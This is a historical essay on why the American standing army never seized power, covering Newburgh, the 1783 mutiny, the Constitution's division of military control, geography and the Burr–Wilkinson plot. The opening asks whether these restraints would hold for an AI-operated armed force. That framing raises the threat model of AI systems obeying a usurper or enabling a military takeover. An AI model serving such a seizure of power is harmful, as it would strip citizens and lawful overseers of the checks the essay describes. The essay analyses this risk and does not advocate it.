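# Why the American standing army never seized power, and whether the reasons would hold for an AI-operated force

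## What has to be explained and how to test it

A standing army is a permanent, paid army that a state keeps up in peacetime. Many of the founders of the United States expected one to destroy the republic, and the Journal of the American Revolution's *Standing Armies* (2018) ranks that danger among the most widely shared ideas in early America. The country still built a standing army, which was tiny at first and has been large since 1940. In 250 years, it has made no organised attempt to overthrow the government. Several of the usual explanations depend on soldiers needing pay, having families and home towns, and being able to refuse an order. These facts may not hold for an AI-operated force, an armed force in which AI systems do most of the work of soldiers and staff, including carrying out orders to use force. Whether the old restraints would carry over depends on which of them kept the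 army from seizing power.

In her book *The State and the Soldier* (2025), Kori Schake, a defence scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, asks why the American military has never staged a coup. In *Can America’s trust in its military survive the present moment?*, an excerpt from the book, Schake writes that no other country has a military as proficient, respected and influential in policy that does not threaten civilian rule. Under standard models, such a military would be tempted to seize power. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying difficulty the civil-military *problématique*. As the Claremont Review of Books' *Officers and Gentlemen* summarises it, a state needs an army strong enough to protect it and must also keep that army from turning on it.

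### What counts as a coup

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually military officers, to remove those who lawfully govern. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) sets out coding rules that later researchers have widely adopted. The plotters must belong to the state apparatus, target the chief executive, and act illegally and openly. An attempt counts even if nobody dies. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 coup by Soviet officials, who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, is coded as a failure.

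Under these rules, Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. They also exclude mutinies that don't target the chief executive, such as a revolt by Nepalese police over bad rations. A country can therefore score zero while its officers conspire, threaten and mutiny. Including conspiracies changes the totals, since they make up 281 of the 1,161 coup events since 1945 in the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*.

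Powell and Thyne also excluded 52 self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes unlawful power, often with the army's help. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 self-coups that took place between 1950 and 2022. In Peru in 1992, President Alberto Fujimori shut down a congress that had resisted his decrees, and the army surrounded the building with tanks to keep legislators out. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, class the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as a failed self-coup and attribute its failure to the lack of military backing. Even on that reading, the United States has never had a military coup.

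### Caesar and the Stuarts

The founders feared standing armies for two different reasons. An opponent of the Constitution, writing in New York as Brutus, distinguished them most clearly in *Brutus 10* in January 1788. Brutus warned that rulers may use an army to support their own usurpations, but also that an army may overturn the government that raised it and set up another to please its leader. Brutus thought the army's own ambition an "equal, and perhaps greater danger".

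The Heritage Foundation's *Army Clause* recounts the founding generation's two stock examples of an army taking power for its commander. Julius Caesar marched a provincial army into Rome and broke the power of the Senate. Oliver Cromwell used the English army to abolish Parliament and ruled as dictator. Neither man began as an outlaw, and the Anti-Federalist writer Brutus pointed out that Caesar held his command by constitutional appointment.

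The other fear, of a ruler with an obedient army, came from the Stuart kings. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 26* that Charles II kept 5,000 regular troops in peacetime on his own authority, and that James II raised the number to 30,000 and paid them out of the civil list, the crown's own income. In the *Bill of Rights* of 1689, Parliament charged James with keeping a standing army in peacetime without its consent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 1* (2024) recounts that the Americans made nearly the same complaint against George III in the Declaration of Independence, six years after British troops had fired into a Boston crowd.

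English pamphleteers had already treated the two dangers as one. According to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2016), the pamphlets of the 1690s cast Cromwell, Charles II and James II alike as villains. This did little harm while the proposed remedy was to have no peacetime army, since that would stop both a general like Caesar and a king like the Stuarts. Once a country keeps an army, the two dangers need different remedies. An army that obeys its civilian superiors without question will never install a general in their place, but it is also what a lawless president would want.

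The absence of coups is thus good evidence about the danger of a general seizing power, as Caesar did, but poor evidence about the danger of a ruler using the army against his subjects, as the Stuarts did. The same is true of Schake's two tests of civil-military health, because both measure obedience. They ask whether the president can dismiss commanders and whether the military will carry out policies it dislikes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Civil-Military Relations Under Trump, With Kori Schake* (2025), the host, James Lindsay, remarked that people used to fear a general on a white horse and now fear what political leaders may do to the military's professionalism. Schake called that the paramount concern.

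### Five explanations and a list

The first candidate explanation is divided control. The Constitution splits military authority among the president, Congress, the courts and the states, so a usurper has no single office to capture. Supreme Court justice Joseph Story's *Commentaries on the Constitution* (1833) stressed that the president commands the army but only Congress can raise one. If divided control has restrained the army, the danger should grow whenever one branch lets another take over its share of control.

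Other scholars explain the absence of coups by how officers think. Saideman, in *Democracy and Coups*, argues that officers in established democracies never consider a coup, let alone weigh its gains and risks, much as hungry people do not consider cannibalism. On this view, the professional norms that military and civilian schools teach should hold even when a crisis creates an opportunity. Saideman's example is the disputed presidential election of 2000, when as far as he could tell nobody asked what the military thought. The norms should also have been weaker in the decades before anyone taught them.

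Another possible explanation is recruitment. A citizen-soldier serves for a limited time and keeps ties to civilian life, so a commander who wants to march on the capital must persuade the troops to attack their own neighbours. Coup risk should therefore rise as more of the army consists of long-service professionals who live apart from the public. James Madison saw armed citizens outside the army as a further check. In *The Federalist 46*, excerpted in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 12*, he estimated that the country could support at most 25,000 to 30,000 regulars, against nearly half a million militiamen.

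Hamilton gave the geographic explanation in *The Federalist 8*, published in November 1787. He argued that constant danger from neighbours forces a state to keep large armies and strengthen its executive, and that people who depend on soldiers for protection come to see them as superiors and eventually as masters. Britain had escaped this because the sea and its navy protected it, while the continental powers had not. If America stayed united, it would be in a position similar to Britain's. If Hamilton was right, liberty should come under threat once the country has to keep a great army in constant readiness.

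The last possible explanation is Congress's control of money. An appropriation is a law by which Congress permits public money to be spent for a stated purpose and time, and the Constitution forbids army appropriations for longer than two years. Story concluded that without a new vote the whole military establishment must fall. Hamilton, writing as Publius, relied more on public alarm than on the loss of funds. He argued that the vote forces a public debate, and that anyone building up an army to crush the republic would have to sustain a conspiracy through successive elections. If civilian control of funding explains why the army never seized power, an army that Congress stops paying should shrink or disband rather than turn on Congress.

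An awkward precedent for the funding argument is the English army that coerced the House of Commons, even though the House had raised and paid it and appointed its generals. *Brutus 8* quotes a speech about it by the British politician William Pulteney. Hamilton faced a related objection, that a force large enough to frighten the public could take what it needed. He replied by asking on what pretext anyone could assemble such a force in peacetime, in a country so safely placed. He conceded that if a real war called for an army big enough to endanger liberty, there was neither prevention nor cure. The best-known case for funding therefore depends on geography keeping the army small. That in turn depends on the citizens, because Hamilton's reason for not fearing a small army was that the community could overpower it.

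Schake gives several explanations without choosing among them. She cites the founders' design of distributed power and George Washington's example, which gave civilian institutions and military norms time to form. She also points to the country's size, with rival cities scattered across it and no single centre to seize. The international setting was benign, while near-constant fighting with Native Americans on the frontier favoured a strong militia and a weak federal army. Skilled politicians also outmanoeuvred the ambitious soldiers. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, she adds that Americans did not want to pay for an army, and calls the whole explanation "multivariate".

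This is probably right as far as it goes, but almost no evidence could refute a list in which every item is "partly" the reason, and such a list doesn't help predict what would happen if half the items disappeared. It does usefully add causes that the five explanations miss, above all individual people. Washington's influence is the hardest cause to test, because the country had only one founding.

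### Testing causes when the outcome never changes

American history has no coups, so researchers can't compare years with coups to years without them, as they ordinarily would. Anything present throughout that history, such as the two-year funding rule or the Atlantic Ocean, fits the record perfectly whether or not it helped prevent a coup. Worldwide data offer limited help, because *Coups and Regimes* notes that researchers have tested around 100 possible causes of coups without reaching a consensus.

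Three kinds of evidence remain. Some periods of American history lacked one of the supposed causes. Some episodes came close to a coup, so we can ask who refused to go further and why. And some other countries had the same cause but suffered coups anyway, which shows that the cause is not enough by itself to prevent one. Pulteney's example shows this for parliamentary funding, at least when the funding has no fixed time limit. Saideman concedes a similar difficulty for the norms of established democracies, since France is one and has had a coup attempt.

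Comparisons with other countries are imperfect evidence because conditions abroad are never quite the same. Near misses at home are easy to exaggerate. Brutus, for example, credited the republic's escape at Newburgh in 1783 to Washington and to officers who still thought of themselves as citizens, but he was arguing against the Constitution's army clause and had reason to exaggerate the danger.

Periods when a proposed cause was missing need the most care, because it is easy to conclude too much from them. Hamilton's explanation was that geography spared the country the burden of keeping a large army ready to fight strong enemies. Since 1940 the United States has kept such an army, and no coup has followed. That refutes the claim that the army would have seized power without this protection, but not the claim that the protection made a coup less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that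 the chance of a coup attempt is 1 in 1,000 each year in a secure country and 1 in 200 in one that must keep a large army. The burden then makes an attempt five times as likely in any year. Yet the chance of 80 years without an attempt is still 0.995⁸⁰, or about 67 per cent, in the burdened country, against 92 per cent in the secure one. It would take about 600 burdened years for the chance of no attempt to fall to 5 per cent.

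Hamilton himself addressed a case that did not fit his theory. The ancient Greek republics fought constantly but did not develop standing armies. He answered that their citizens were the soldiers, whereas modern people are busy with trade and farming, and modern states have the revenue to pay a separate army. Adding a condition like this is fair if it can be checked against other cases, but it is worth very little if it only explains away the one that did not fit.

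The other trap is that when two causes are each sufficient, each can hide the other's effect. Suppose that divided control and professional norms were each enough to prevent a coup. There would be no coup in the decades before officers had professional training, because control was divided, and none in a later period when Congress neglected its share of control, because of the norms. Neither restraint would appear necessary, but the army would be free to act if both failed. The most informative periods are therefore those in which several restraints weakened at once. Such periods are rare in American history, but replacing soldiers with AI systems could weaken several restraints together.

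## The army crises of 1783 and the Constitution's division of control

The army came closest to turning on the government in 1783, before the Constitution existed. Congress could not pay its soldiers, American officers had not yet learned a professional code, and the end of the war with Britain left thousands of armed men with a grievance and nothing to do. Two crises followed, in March and June. English writers had warned that an army could threaten its own government, and the framers of the Constitution had now seen this for themselves. Four years after the crises, they divided control of the army among several offices.

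### The English inheritance

John Trenchard, a radical Whig, concluded from Cromwell's expulsion of Parliament that "the Constitution must either break the Army, or the Army will destroy the Constitution" (quoted in the Alexander Hamilton Society's *To Raise an Army*). He and Walter Moyle stated this view in the title of their 1697 pamphlet, *An Argument Shewing that a Standing Army Is Inconsistent with a Free Government*.

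By then, Parliament had chosen to limit the army rather than abolish it. The Bill of Rights required Parliament's consent for a standing army, and the Mutiny Act of 1689 authorized the army for only a year at a time. The crown had to keep returning to Parliament to hold its soldiers under military law.

The reformer James Burgh thought this yearly vote was worth very little. If a king neglected to call a parliament for twenty years, he wrote in *Political Disquisitions* in 1774, the people would lose as much as if he had abolished it by edict. Burgh also argued that, even though the army had not yet enslaved Britain, a free people should depend on its constitution rather than on the moderation of its army's commanders. Americans knew the book well enough that in October 1787 a critic of the Constitution, writing as A Democratic Federalist, referred readers to it for the whole case against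 standing armies. In March 1783, however, Americans could depend only on their commander's moderation.

### Newburgh, March 1783

The officers wanted money that Congress had promised but could not raise. Congress had voted them half-pay for life in October 1780, after the generals sent Alexander McDougall to Philadelphia to hint at mass resignations. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax. It asked the states to approve a 5 per cent duty on imports, but the proposal failed when Rhode Island refused and Virginia withdrew its consent. The historian Markus Huenemoerder recounts that the officers, encamped at Newburgh on the Hudson River, feared that Congress would forget them once peace came.

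McDougall went back to Philadelphia at the end of December 1782 with a petition to exchange the half-pay for a lump sum. His delegation told a committee of Congress that there was reason to dread "at least a mutiny" if it went home with nothing, according to notes quoted in *The Newburgh Conspiracy* (De Angelis, 2019). Robert Morris, who ran the national finances, his assistant Gouverneur Morris, and Congressman Alexander Hamilton all wanted a national tax, and the unpaid army was the most frightening creditor they could point to in arguing for one. Congress still voted the lump sum down in early February. McDougall then urged General Henry Knox to have the army declare that it would not disband until it was paid. Knox, who had drafted the petition, would not defy Congress openly.

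On 10 March two unsigned papers by Major John Armstrong circulated in the camp. In one, he called the officers to a meeting the next day. In the other, he urged them to take a bolder tone with Congress and reminded them that they had an "alternative". If the war continued, they could withdraw into unsettled country and leave the civilians undefended. If peace came, they could keep their weapons until Congress paid them, much as the English army of the 1640s had done.

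Washington forbade the meeting and called an official one for 15 March. He explained in a letter to Hamilton that he had wanted to stop the officers from acting in anger, because he thought it easier to turn people from a wrong path than to undo hasty steps. The change also meant that Washington was present when the angry officers found out how many others were ready to defy Congress. He had let them think he would not attend.

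In *George Washington's Newburgh Address, March 15, 1783*, Washington condemned Armstrong's plan as both shameful and impracticable. Officers who marched into the wilderness would have to leave their farms behind, and either abandon their wives and children or take them along to starve. Threats would only delay their pay. He said Congress was slow because it had many interests to reconcile, and he pledged his own services to get the officers what it owed them. Officers who distrusted Congress could still trust Washington, and the historian David Head, interviewed for From the Desk's *George Washington and the Newburgh Conspiracy*, considers this pledge more persuasive than any of the arguments.

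Washington then began to read a congressman's letter aloud, could not make out the handwriting, and put on spectacles he had owned for only a month. He remarked that he had grown grey and almost blind in his country's service. Some of the officers wept, and any plan to defy Congress ended.

A week later, on 22 March, Congress voted the officers five years' full pay in place of the half-pay. Several members who had opposed this in February changed their minds when the news from Newburgh arrived. Lieutenants received $1,500 and generals $10,000, in notes that many officers sold to speculators at a steep discount. The affair was only a partial victory for civilian control. The officers submitted to their commander, but Congress gave way to a demand that it had rejected before they threatened it, which set a precedent that a less scrupulous officer corps might have used.

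### Was a coup ever near?

Richard Kohn argued in 1970 that the two Morrises and Hamilton turned to a faction of hot-headed young officers around General Horatio Gates after ordinary lobbying failed. In Kohn's account, the politicians meant to set off a mutiny and have it suppressed at once, to frighten the states into conceding a tax. According to Huenemoerder's summary of the dispute, Paul David Nelson in 1972 and Edward Skeen in 1974 denied both that the politicians had instigated the plot and that anyone had seriously advocated a coup.

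Kohn and Skeen disagreed less than this suggests. Kohn conceded that a coup was neither realistic nor likely, and that the politicians did not want one. According to *Washington at Newburgh* (Claremont Review of Books, 2005), he still called Newburgh the closest an American army has ever come to revolt or coup in his later work. Both judgments can be right, because there are few similar incidents to compare it with.

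Witnesses disagreed about the mood in the camp. Timothy Pickering, the quartermaster general, reported that officers widely praised Armstrong's address, while Benjamin Walker, one of Washington's aides, thought only a handful liked it. In *The journals of Major Samuel Shaw*, Knox's aide recorded that the prospect of peace had kept the army quiet until the address appeared. Head notes that Armstrong published a second letter two days later to defend himself, which suggests that the first was received coolly. Washington wrote to Hamilton of men "wavering on a tremendous precipice", but Hamilton was a congressman and Washington wanted money for the army, so he had a reason to exaggerate the danger.

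The evidence favours Skeen on the narrow question of a coup. Armstrong proposed that the army keep its weapons and wait, not that it remove the government. Powell and Thyne's coding rules would exclude the episode because it was at most a plot. The officers would also have needed followers, and Head points out that most of the army were enlisted men, who wanted to go home and had no interest in fighting for their officers' pensions.

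Brutus took a darker view of the affair in the tenth essay, claiming that the address had affected the officers "like an electric shock". He thought that if Washington and a few other senior men had supported it, the army would have refused to disband. Men of rank who disliked republican government would then have joined the army, and a new constitution would have been imposed on the country by force. The first step is doubtful if the enlisted men would have gone home anyway. But Brutus's main point, that the character of a few men had saved the republic, does not depend on the later steps. He argued that nobody could count on the same men refusing a second time.

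Thomas Jefferson also thought that the "moderation and virtue of a single character", Washington, had probably saved the revolution from ending in the loss of liberty. Washington strengthened the example on 23 December 1783, when he handed his commission back to Congress and went home. According to the Claremont Review of Books, the inside cover of the army's Field Manual 1 retells his Newburgh speech to explain the military's role in a democracy. So Washington's influence may have worked directly in 1783 and later through the norms that officers built on his example. Of the two, only the norms could help a country whose army has a different commander.

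### The mutiny that drove Congress out of Philadelphia

Three months after Newburgh, other soldiers did threaten Congress directly. Congress had ordered Washington to begin sending troops home but still had no money for their back pay. On 13 June the sergeants of the Philadelphia garrison, whose men had received nothing since December, refused to accept discharge until they were paid. On 17 June about ninety soldiers at Lancaster, about sixty miles west, set out to join them. Zellers-Frederick (2024), in *The Mutiny of 1783*, puts the combined force at more than 500.

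Congress had no troops of its own in the city that it could trust. It asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Executive Council, which met one floor above it in the State House, to call out the militia. John Dickinson, the council's president, refused. He thought the militia's temper "could not be relied on" unless the soldiers first attacked people or property, according to the record for 21 June reprinted in Rebels With Cause's *Congress Flees to Princeton 1783*.

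That afternoon between 300 and 500 soldiers surrounded the building and posted sentries at the doors. They demanded that the state council let them choose their own officers within twenty minutes, though some pointed their muskets at the windows of Congress. Elias Boudinot, the president of Congress, complained that the soldiers had kept its members prisoner for three hours and that not one citizen had come to help. The members then walked out through a crowd of jeering soldiers. After a second siege on 24 June they left for Princeton, New Jersey, where they sat for four months, according to Princeton University's *Congress at Princeton*.

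Washington learned of the mutiny on 24 June and at once sent 1,500 men under General Robert Howe. Pennsylvania called out its militia only after Congress had left and a rumour had spread that the soldiers would attack the bank. More than 500 militiamen turned out once they heard that Howe was coming. The leaders of the mutiny fled, and the other mutineers gave up. A military court sentenced two sergeants to death, but Congress pardoned them.

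Zellers-Frederick calls this the only successful insurrection against the government in American history, because it forced Congress from its capital. The soldiers wanted their pay and none of them proposed to govern, so it was not a coup. It is still in some ways more useful evidence than Newburgh, because soldiers actually used force and other people had to decide whether to resist them.

The mutiny reflects rather poorly on citizen-soldiers. Washington described most of the mutineers as "Soldiers of a day", and most had served five months or less, although veterans of an earlier mutiny were among them. Recent ties to civilian life did not stop these recruits from pointing muskets at their representatives. Armed citizens did not protect Congress either. The physician Benjamin Rush reported that when officers tried to assemble one militia battalion, thirteen men appeared. The others felt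 that the country had wronged the soldiers and that the dignity of Congress was not worth risking their lives for. Long-serving regiments that obeyed Washington ended the mutiny, together with militiamen who came forward once those regiments were on the road.

### Who holds which power

The delegates who met in 1787 to write a constitution distrusted armies but wanted to be able to have one. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts tried to limit the size of the peacetime force. Jonathan Dayton of New Jersey replied that countries generally prepare for war in peacetime, and the final text set no limit. Even James Madison, who wanted a stronger government, warned the delegates that a standing force combined with an "overgrown Executive" would not long be safe for liberty. The Alexander Hamilton Society argues that the delegates applied the same solution to the army as to government as a whole, which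 was to separate power.

| Power | Who holds it | Which fear it addresses | How it would obstruct a plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising and funding the army | Congress, voting army money for at most two years at a time | A ruler using the army | A president cannot lawfully enlarge the army on his own authority, as James II did |
| Declaring war | Congress | A ruler using the army | A president cannot lawfully declare a war to justify a larger army |
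| Regulating the army | Congress, which writes military law | Both | Neither a president nor a general can redefine mutiny to suit a plot |
| Command | The elected president | The army's own ambition | No general holds supreme command, and the president can relieve one who plots |
| Choosing senior officers | The president nominates and commissions them, and the Senate confirms them | Both | A president needs the Senate's agreement to promote followers, and a general cannot promote his own |
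| The militia | States appoint its officers and train it; Congress provides for calling it out; the president commands it in national service | Both | A usurper faces armed men whose officers owe their posts to somebody else |
| Troops belonging to states | States need Congress's consent to keep them in peacetime | The army's own ambition | An ambitious commander has no separate state army to recruit |
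| The capital | Congress governs a federal district | The army's own ambition | Congress does not have to ask a state to protect it |
| Judgment | Courts hear cases of unlawful detention; the House impeaches and the Senate tries | A ruler using the army | Courts can free opponents whom soldiers have jailed, and a president who loses office loses command |

If a general decided to march on the capital, the president could dismiss him with a single order. Any officer who kept following him would then be following a private citizen, and would be guilty of mutiny under laws passed by Congress. State governors would also have militias that the general did not command. These powers would give every subordinate a reason to refuse the general's orders and someone else to report to, though they could not physically stop him.

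A president who wants to rule unlawfully needs soldiers, money and compliant officers, and to get each he must persuade people who may want to stop him. He has an advantage over the general because he starts with lawful command. His orders look lawful until someone with authority declares that they aren't, and the most important ones may take only an afternoon to carry out.

The Constitution's checks on the army work slowly. Funding lapses in months or years, the Senate can block only the next promotion, and a trial of the president takes weeks. These powers can prevent a usurper from gradually assembling a loyal force, but they are nearly useless once the soldiers are in the street. In June 1783, Congress departed only eleven days after the sergeants' first refusal. When events move that fast, the outcome depends on whom the troops obey and whether other troops will oppose them.

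### Could written rules bind an armed body?

Khatiri's *'The State and the Soldier' Review* reports Schake's count that 13 of the 85 *Federalist* essays deal with the danger of an army subverting republican government. The first reply to the critics was that they had ignored what the Constitution said. According to a University of Louisville guide, Hamilton devoted *The Federalist 24* to this charge, pointing out that the Constitution gave the power to raise armies to the legislature, not the president.

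Brutus wanted a rule that would apply before an army existed. He proposed a clause forbidding peacetime troops except for guards at arsenals, garrisons at necessary frontier posts, and forces raised when a foreign power threatened to attack. Even then, two-thirds of both houses would have to agree. He conceded that Congress would need discretion to meet emergencies and that wide discretion would let it evade the ban, so he relied on the two-thirds vote to prevent evasion.

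Hamilton objected in *The Federalist 25* that a country in danger will break a rule against peacetime armies, and that rulers who break one rule from necessity become more willing to break others. He cited Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, which had both raised troops in peacetime to deal with disorder. Brutus answered that neither state had been at peace, since both faced armed resistance, and that Massachusetts had enlisted its men for only six months. Brutus has the stronger case on the examples, but Hamilton's general point still holds, because Congress would have to judge when a threat justified an army, and two-thirds of its members could plausibly vote for one out of fear.

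Like Hamilton, Madison had little faith in written limits on power. He called them "parchment barriers" in *The Federalist 48*, and in *The Federalist 51* he proposed to back them with self-interest by giving the holders of each office the means and the motive to resist the others. Applied to the army, this means that senators would be expected to block a president's favourite general to protect their own power, whether or not they are virtuous.

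The Federalists expected the state governments to resist too. Brutus thought this was a poor safeguard. A state legislature could not lawfully stop Congress from using its constitutional powers, so it could only rouse the people to resist. He wrote that such resistance sometimes corrects a government's abuses but more often destroys the government.

Both sides doubted that words alone would restrain soldiers. Brutus wanted to keep the army too small to be dangerous, while Madison wanted to divide control of it among officeholders who would jealously guard their own powers. Madison's scheme is weak because most of those officeholders are unarmed. The Senate can refuse to confirm a general, but that matters only if colonels then refuse the general's orders.

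### What the division can and cannot explain

The Constitution's division of control cannot explain why the army submitted at Newburgh, because most of that division did not yet exist. There was no president, and Congress appointed the generals, wrote the regulations and set the strategy.

In 1783 military authority was divided between Congress and the states, and the division did harm. Congress promised pay that the states would not fund, which produced the grievance at Newburgh. When soldiers later mutinied, Congress needed a militia that Pennsylvania would not call out. The Constitution dealt with both problems by centralising power. It let Congress tax, provide for calling out the militia against insurrections, and govern its own capital. Zellers-Frederick connects the last two powers to the mutiny. The framers divided control of the army more finely than before only within the national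 government. The founders' experience therefore doesn't fit a general claim that dividing military authority makes a country safer. The effect depends on which powers are divided and whether somebody can still act in an emergency.

The clauses also give each branch lawful grounds for refusing to cooperate with a usurper, but the refusal has force only if officers care which orders are lawful, which the clauses do not ensure. In the speech reprinted in *Brutus 8*, William Pulteney told the House of Commons that military law punished disobedience so fast and so severely that no officer dared to dispute his commander. If an officer were ordered to pull his own father out of the House, "he must do it". An army trained in that way would carry out a dismissed general's orders, or a lawless president's, as readily as any others. The division of control therefore needs soldiers who obey almost without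 question but still notice when the person giving the order has lost the right to give it.

Even conscientious officers may be unable to tell which branch the Constitution requires them to obey. The president commands the army and Congress makes its rules, but the Constitution does not define exactly where a rule ends and a command begins. When the president and Congress conflict, as they did in 1867, each can accuse the other of usurpation and demand obedience on constitutional grounds. An officer who receives conflicting orders must choose between them, and his choice helps decide who governs.

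## A small army far from strong enemies, 1789 to 1860

An officer's choice between rival superiors matters most if he has troops near the capital. Between 1789 and 1860 almost no American officer did. The army was tiny and mostly stationed far from Washington, and no neighbour was strong enough to conquer the country. These facts explain fairly well why no general could have ruled the United States, but they explain poorly why generals obeyed, because the two most alarming commanders of the period used their distance from Washington to escape control.

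### What Hamilton and Tocqueville argued

Hamilton wrote *The Federalist 8* to persuade New Yorkers to join a stronger union. He argued that the Atlantic could protect a country only if it had no strong enemies on its own side of the ocean. If the states separated, he reasoned, the weaker ones would raise disciplined armies and build forts to match their larger neighbours. The larger states would soon tire of losing to them and do the same. North America would then have armies like Europe's and governments drifting towards monarchy. People living in continual alarm would accept this because they would rather be safe than entirely free.

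The French magistrate Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the country in 1831, made a related case in *Democracy in America*. He argued that Americans had no neighbours to fear, so they needed neither great armies nor great generals. This also spared them military glory, which he thought more dangerous to a republic than invasion or heavy taxes. In a later part of the book, excerpted as *War and the Military in American Democracies*, he explained why a democracy's army would be restless. Its officers get their standing only from their rank, unlike aristocratic officers, who have it from birth. Everyone therefore wants promotion, but promotion is slow in peacetime, so the army comes to want war or revolution. He thought the Americans avoided this danger because they needed only a few thousand soldiers, an advantage he called "peculiar to America, not to democracy".

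Geography could restrain an army in three ways. A country far from strong enemies needs few soldiers, it can scatter them along a remote frontier, and if its people are also spread out, no one can take control of the country by capturing a single city.

### Few soldiers

*Armed Forces and Veterans*, a chapter of the federal government's historical statistics, gives the army's strength for most years from 1789. The table sets some of these figures beside those from the nearest census. The figures for 1845 come from *The Regular Army Before the Civil War* (Newell 2014).

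| Year | Soldiers | Population | Soldiers per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 | 718 | 3.9 million (1790) | 18 |
| 1820 | 10,554 | 9.6 million | 110 |
| 1845 | about 7,300 | about 20 million | 37 |
| 1860 | 16,215 | 31.4 million | 52 |

In 1845 Belgium, which lay among the great powers of Europe, kept about 30,000 soldiers for just over 4 million people. That was roughly twenty times as many soldiers per person as the United States had. Mexico had more than 18,000 regulars for 7 million people.

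Distance made a small army possible, but other things also kept it small. MacGregor, in *The Formative Years, 1783-1812*, points to the states' jealousy of the federal government, an empty treasury, and Americans' reluctance to enlist. The government could never fill even the regiments Congress had authorised.

The ocean did not remove every pretext for a larger force. In 1798, when French ships were seizing American merchant vessels, Congress authorised thousands of extra troops, and Hamilton became their commander in practice. History Unplugged Podcast's *Why America's Military Never Became a Threat to Democracy* (2026), which introduces an interview with Schake, lists Hamilton's ambition to use an army for foreign conquest among the early tests of civilian control. President John Adams made peace with France, and in 1800 Congress disbanded the new regiments.

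A few hundred mutineers drove Congress out of Philadelphia in 1783, so even a small army can seize a building. But Hamilton argued that it could not go on to govern against the will of most of the people. That seems right for an army of 16,000 in a country of 31 million, provided that the people resist.

He also expected a dangerous position and a large army to end in the rule of one man. Belgium had both, yet its parliamentary monarchy survived, although two generals plotted against it in 1841. A large army may not make a coup likely, even if a small one makes it harder.

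These years were also a fair test of Tocqueville's theory of frustrated ambition, because promotion in the American army was very slow. Newell calculates that before the Civil War it took an average of 44 years to become a colonel in the artillery and 37 in the infantry. The officers did not revolt, but many of them left. Of the 1,063 living graduates of the military academy at West Point in 1861, 313 had resigned to try civilian careers, among them Ulysses S. Grant and William T. Sherman. In a growing economy, an ambitious officer had better prospects in civilian life than in a conspiracy. Cheap land and open trades may therefore have protected the republic as much as the ocean did, but such opportunities restrain only soldiers who want something that civilian life can give them.

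### Scattered posts and a minor capital

In 1789 nearly all of the army lived in a string of forts along the Ohio River. By 1860 it had 76 forts west of the Mississippi, most of them garrisoned by one or two companies. Newell counts 197 combat companies on the eve of the Civil War, with only 18 east of the Mississippi. At the usual 30 to 40 enlisted men each, those 18 companies had 540 to 720 men in total. A general who wanted to march on Washington would first have had to gather troops from dozens of garrisons, over weeks or months, without raising suspicion.

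This made a plot difficult, but it also left the government with few troops to defend itself. When southern states began to secede in the winter of 1860, secessionists took most of the federal forts and arsenals in the South.

The army was not scattered during the Mexican War of 1846 to 1848. By October 1845 General Zachary Taylor had already gathered 3,860 men in Texas, about half of the regular army. In 1847 General Winfield Scott captured Mexico City with about 10,000 men. Scott was a Whig with presidential hopes, and he was on bad terms with the Democratic president, James K. Polk. Early in 1848, while Scott's army still occupied the Mexican capital, Polk removed him from command, and Scott complied.

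Scott could hardly have marched that army to Washington, which was more than 1,500 miles away. He also could not count on his soldiers to stay after their enlistments expired, as a general seizing power would need them to. In the middle of the campaign, seven volunteer regiments totaling 3,700 men went home when their enlistments ended, and he had to wait at Puebla for replacements. After the peace, Congress disbanded the volunteers, and the army shrank from 47,319 in 1848 to 10,744 a year later.

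The lack of a dominant city is the best supported of the three mechanisms. Tocqueville ranked it among the chief causes of the republic's survival, though he feared city crowds intimidating the government rather than troops. He thought most democracies were vulnerable at the capital. In *Some Considerations On War In Democratic Communities*, another chapter of the book, he argued that a democracy is lost once an invader takes its capital, because isolated citizens have nothing else to rally around.

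British troops captured Washington in August 1814 and burned the Capitol and the president's house, but the government returned within days and the war continued. The states still had their own legislatures and militias, and the money was in New York, Philadelphia and Boston. A general who seized Washington would have gained very little more than the British did, unless officials elsewhere kept obeying orders issued from there. The federal division of power contributed at least as much to this protection as geography did.

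### A general in Spanish pay

James Wilkinson began taking money from Spain in 1787, while he was a merchant in Kentucky, and was the army's senior officer for most of the years from 1796 to 1812. Spain, which then held Florida, Texas and Mexico, was too weak to threaten the United States with invasion but had the money to bribe a general.

In 1805 Wilkinson began planning an expedition in the West with Aaron Burr, who had just left office as vice-president. Historians still disagree about what Burr intended. He may have wanted to detach the western states, conquer Mexico, or do whichever proved possible. Either scheme depended on Wilkinson, who commanded the troops on the Spanish frontier.

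In October 1806 Wilkinson received a coded letter announcing that Burr was on his way. He decided to betray Burr instead of joining him, and revealed the conspiracy in a letter to President Thomas Jefferson. The letter took about five weeks to reach Washington. Jefferson issued a proclamation against the expedition, Ohio militiamen seized most of its boats, and Burr surrendered in the Mississippi Territory in January 1807 with perhaps a hundred followers. A jury in Richmond acquitted him of treason later that year.

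Wilkinson used the emergency to act rather like a military dictator in New Orleans. He arrested suspects without warrants, ignored judges who ordered their release, and sent several of the suspects east. The Supreme Court freed two of these prisoners in February 1807. Wilkinson survived congressional inquiries and a court-martial, and full proof that Spain had paid him came out only after his death.

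Wilkinson, a corrupt general, stopped the plot out of self-interest, apparently because he judged that Burr would fail. Professional norms had nothing to do with it, and the Constitution's checks came into play only after he had changed sides. The army's size did matter, because its 2,653 men in 1806 were too few to conquer much even if all of them had followed him. Distance put the national government out of the plotters' reach, but it also let Wilkinson conspire for years without supervision and made the western settlements look easy to split off. Burr's scheme would not count as a coup under Powell and Thyne's rules, because he was not trying to remove the president. In a large country with a remote army, commanders may be more likely to try to split off a province than to attempt a coup.

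### Jackson in Florida

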